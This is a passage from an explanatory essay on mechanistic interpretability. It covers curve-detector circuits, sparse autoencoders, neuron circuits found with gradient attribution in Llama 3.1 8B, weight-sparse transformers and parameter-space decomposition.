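The file that stores an artificial network lists the weight, or strength, of every connection, so researchers don't have to estimate it. But it is hard to interpret millions of weights.

*Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on image networks, gave one of the first convincing examples of explaining a unit by its connections. In InceptionV1, a curve detector takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. It has positive weights from detectors of curves that point in a similar direction, and these weights are laid out along an arc. Its weights from detectors of the opposite curve are negative. So the neuron responds to short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one.

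A very small version has three positions along an arc. At each position, one earlier detector reports a piece that bends the right way (+1) and another reports a piece that bends the wrong way (−1). With a bias of −2, the output is

h = max(0, right pieces − wrong pieces − 2)

The output is 1 for three right pieces, and 0 for one or two right pieces or three wrong ones. A researcher can see this from the weights without showing the network any pictures. *Curve Circuits*, a 2021 follow-up, traced the real detectors back through the earlier layers, where filters for simple edges feed into line detectors, which feed into early curve detectors.

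The neuron therefore has a clear transformation and a clear tuning, and we know at least part of its role, since later layers use curves to build more complicated shapes. But we can interpret its weights only because the earlier neurons also have clear tunings. If each of the six inputs had responded to curves, fur and car doors, we would have learned much less from the same six weights.

The essay contains an example of this problem. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. From there on, a wiring diagram between neurons mixes the dog and car signals, which is one reason researchers began to look for units other than neurons.

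### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, one solution is to find the directions that features occupy and draw the wiring diagram between those. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find them. It takes a list x of the model's activations, turns it into a longer list f, most of which should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

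rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_pre

In a common version, training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each x from only a few entries of f. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of W_dec, and researchers hope that each entry stands for a single understandable feature.

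An SAE with three entries could represent the three features stored in two units at 120 degrees to one another by using the three feature directions and reading them with dot products. When only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0), f is (1, 0, 0), and the SAE rebuilds x exactly. When the first two features are present, x is (0.5, 0.87) and f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the rebuilt x is only half as long as it should be. The missing half is an *error term*, a part of the model's activity that the SAE leaves unexplained.

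Adding a fourth entry for the first two features together can remove this error. Let the fourth direction be (0.5, 0.87), and let every entry be ReLU(2d − 1), where d is the dot product of x with that entry's direction. The first two features together now give f = (0, 0, 0, 1), which rebuilds x perfectly and has a smaller penalty than (1, 1, 0, 0). But the entry for the first feature is now 0 even though that feature is present. If the first feature were "dog" and the second were "brown", the dog entry would be 0 for brown dogs.

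Something similar happens in practice, and researchers call it *absorption*. Large SAEs also split one feature into several narrower ones. Arora and colleagues give both as reasons to doubt that SAE features are the right units, along with error terms and the cost of training an SAE for every model. They also cite studies from 2025 in which simpler methods that use labelled examples beat SAEs at detecting concepts or steering a model. They argue that the case for abandoning neurons also rested on a weak comparison, because earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the wrong set of numbers.

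### Testing neurons against SAE features

That set was the MLP's output, the list of numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and changing one neuron's activation typically changes nearly all of them a little. To preserve that neuron's effect, a researcher would need to keep only one number when working with activations, but thousands when working with outputs. Arora and colleagues think this is why circuits made from outputs needed about a hundred times as many parts, since the outputs, unlike the activations, are not a privileged basis.

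They compared both choices with SAE features on sentence openings from an existing benchmark of subject-verb agreement:

| Opening | Verb that agrees | Verb if the subject's number changes |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each of the four patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. The score m was the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one.

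They measured faithfulness much as Mueller and colleagues did, fixing every neuron outside the circuit at its average. For *completeness*, they did the reverse, fixing the neurons in the circuit and letting the rest work:

completeness = (m(without circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

A good circuit has a completeness near 0, despite the name. If m is 4 for the whole model, 1 with everything fixed and 1.3 with only the circuit fixed, completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.1.

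Completeness detects a failure that faithfulness misses. If either unit A or unit B is enough for a task, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But B can still perform the task when A is removed, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found scored nearly perfectly on both measures, so it is unlikely that another group outside the circuit could do the same job on these sentences.

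### Choosing the neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the researchers treated the same neuron at two token positions as two parts. Removing the parts one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each part's importance from gradients.

A plain gradient can badly misestimate a neuron's effect. Suppose the score is m = min(1, v), and a neuron's activation v is 3 in one sentence and 0 in the other. Changing v from 3 to 0 lowers m by 1. But at v = 3 a small change in v doesn't affect m, so the gradient is 0 and the neuron looks irrelevant. One remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the slope over the path from 0 to 3. The average here is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in v, which is 3, gives the correct answer, 1. Arora and colleagues used ten steps along the path, each of which needs its own pass through the model.

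*RelP*, the method that worked best, needs only one pass. At v = 3, m equals v × 1/3. RelP treats the 1/3 as a constant, so the slope is 1/3 and the estimate is again 1. In the real model, it treats the multipliers in the activation functions, in attention and in the rescaling of the residual stream as constants. For neurons that multiply two weighted sums, RelP also halves the gradients. If the sums are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but adding up each sum times its full gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6, split between the two inputs.

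With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but RelP eliminated the difference. The researchers used these estimates only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. The choice of method still limits which neurons can be found. Entropy neurons, for example, work through the rescaling that RelP freezes, so they would get almost no credit.

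### What a small circuit leaves open

A circuit of 200 neurons out of several hundred thousand is impressively small, but it doesn't follow that each neuron has one meaning. For the pattern "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated the important neurons. In this model an activation can be negative as well as positive, so each neuron has two sets of texts:

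| Neuron | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | Plural nouns in several languages | (not analysed) |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to", less cleanly | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | The English word "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English |

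The first neuron's tuning fits the task well. The thirdneuron's tuning is hard to describe in a single phrase, although its positive side is clearly useful for choosing between "has" and "have" and may be the only side that matters on these sentences. A small circuit shows that a few neurons account for the behavior on these sentences, but each could do something unrelated on other text. The seven-neuron network for Universal AND is another example. A circuit of just N6 and N7 can compute whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, but N6 also contributes to five other ANDs.

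Templates make circuits look smaller in another way. Fixing a neuron at its average removes only what varies from one sentence to the next, so a circuit can leave out a steady input like the one in the birdsong example. Neurons that recognise English, or recognise that a verb should come next, might be active in all of these sentences, and the model could depend on them entirely even if they weren't among the 200. When Arora and colleagues set neurons to 0 instead, neurons still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives, but this only compares methods and doesn't remove the problem.

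Even a short list of neurons can have a large wiring diagram. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only the most important connections between them, but they needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably thorough circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

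### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then tried a task whose steps are easier to name. To give the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to find such steps in a different model. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about different cities.

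For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large estimated effect on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of some other state, as one would expect if the group stood for Texas.

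This is better evidence about roles than the agreement task, because each group comes with a prediction about how the answer should change. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions fitted the explanation, and nobody has a similar explanation for the other 234. They could also multiply each group's activations by a different factor, and a factor of −4 may put the model in a state it never enters on its own.

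Arora and colleagues tested one neuron more systematically. It is in layer 23 and is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. In most of them, this change alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The study therefore provides a tuning, a role and a direct test of that role for a single unit in a large language model. However, it shows the role only for questions about capitals in this format, and it doesn't show what else the neuron does.

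### Networks trained with few connections

One can train a network to have few connections from the start, instead of searching a dense network for a small circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few input and output connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

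In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The remaining circuit uses two MLP neurons. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, so the model can write the matching mark. A person can follow the whole circuit and say what each neuron contributes.

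So a trained language model can have neurons whose transformation, tuning and role all fit together, at least for some tasks. Missing connections help because each one rules out a direct influence between two neurons, as in the digit networks of Lappalainen and colleagues. But the training was designed to make these neurons readable, so the result doesn't tell us that neurons in ordinary models are similar. For a given size, models with fewer connections are also worse at predicting text, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights.

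### Splitting up the weights

SAEs divide up a network's activations, but its weights determine how it computes, so some researchers try to divide up the weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

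For example, take a layer with two neurons and two inputs, and the weights

W = [3 1; 1 3]

where each row belongs to a neuron. Suppose that the inputs are always multiples of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Then we can split the weights into

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

On the input (1, 1), the first part gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). The layer contains two separate mechanisms, and on each of these inputs only one of them has a nonzero output. Both mechanisms use both neurons, so a list of what each neuron does would not show this division.

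Unlike an SAE, this approach leaves no part of the weights unexplained, because the components must add up to W. Which components are best still depends on the inputs. If the same layer usually received (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input would need both of the parts above, and a better split would be by column:

[3 1; 1 3] = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

The weights and each neuron's transformation are the same in both cases. Someone with only the complete list of weights could not tell which division described what the layer was doing.

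Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Finding good components in a large language model is much harder.
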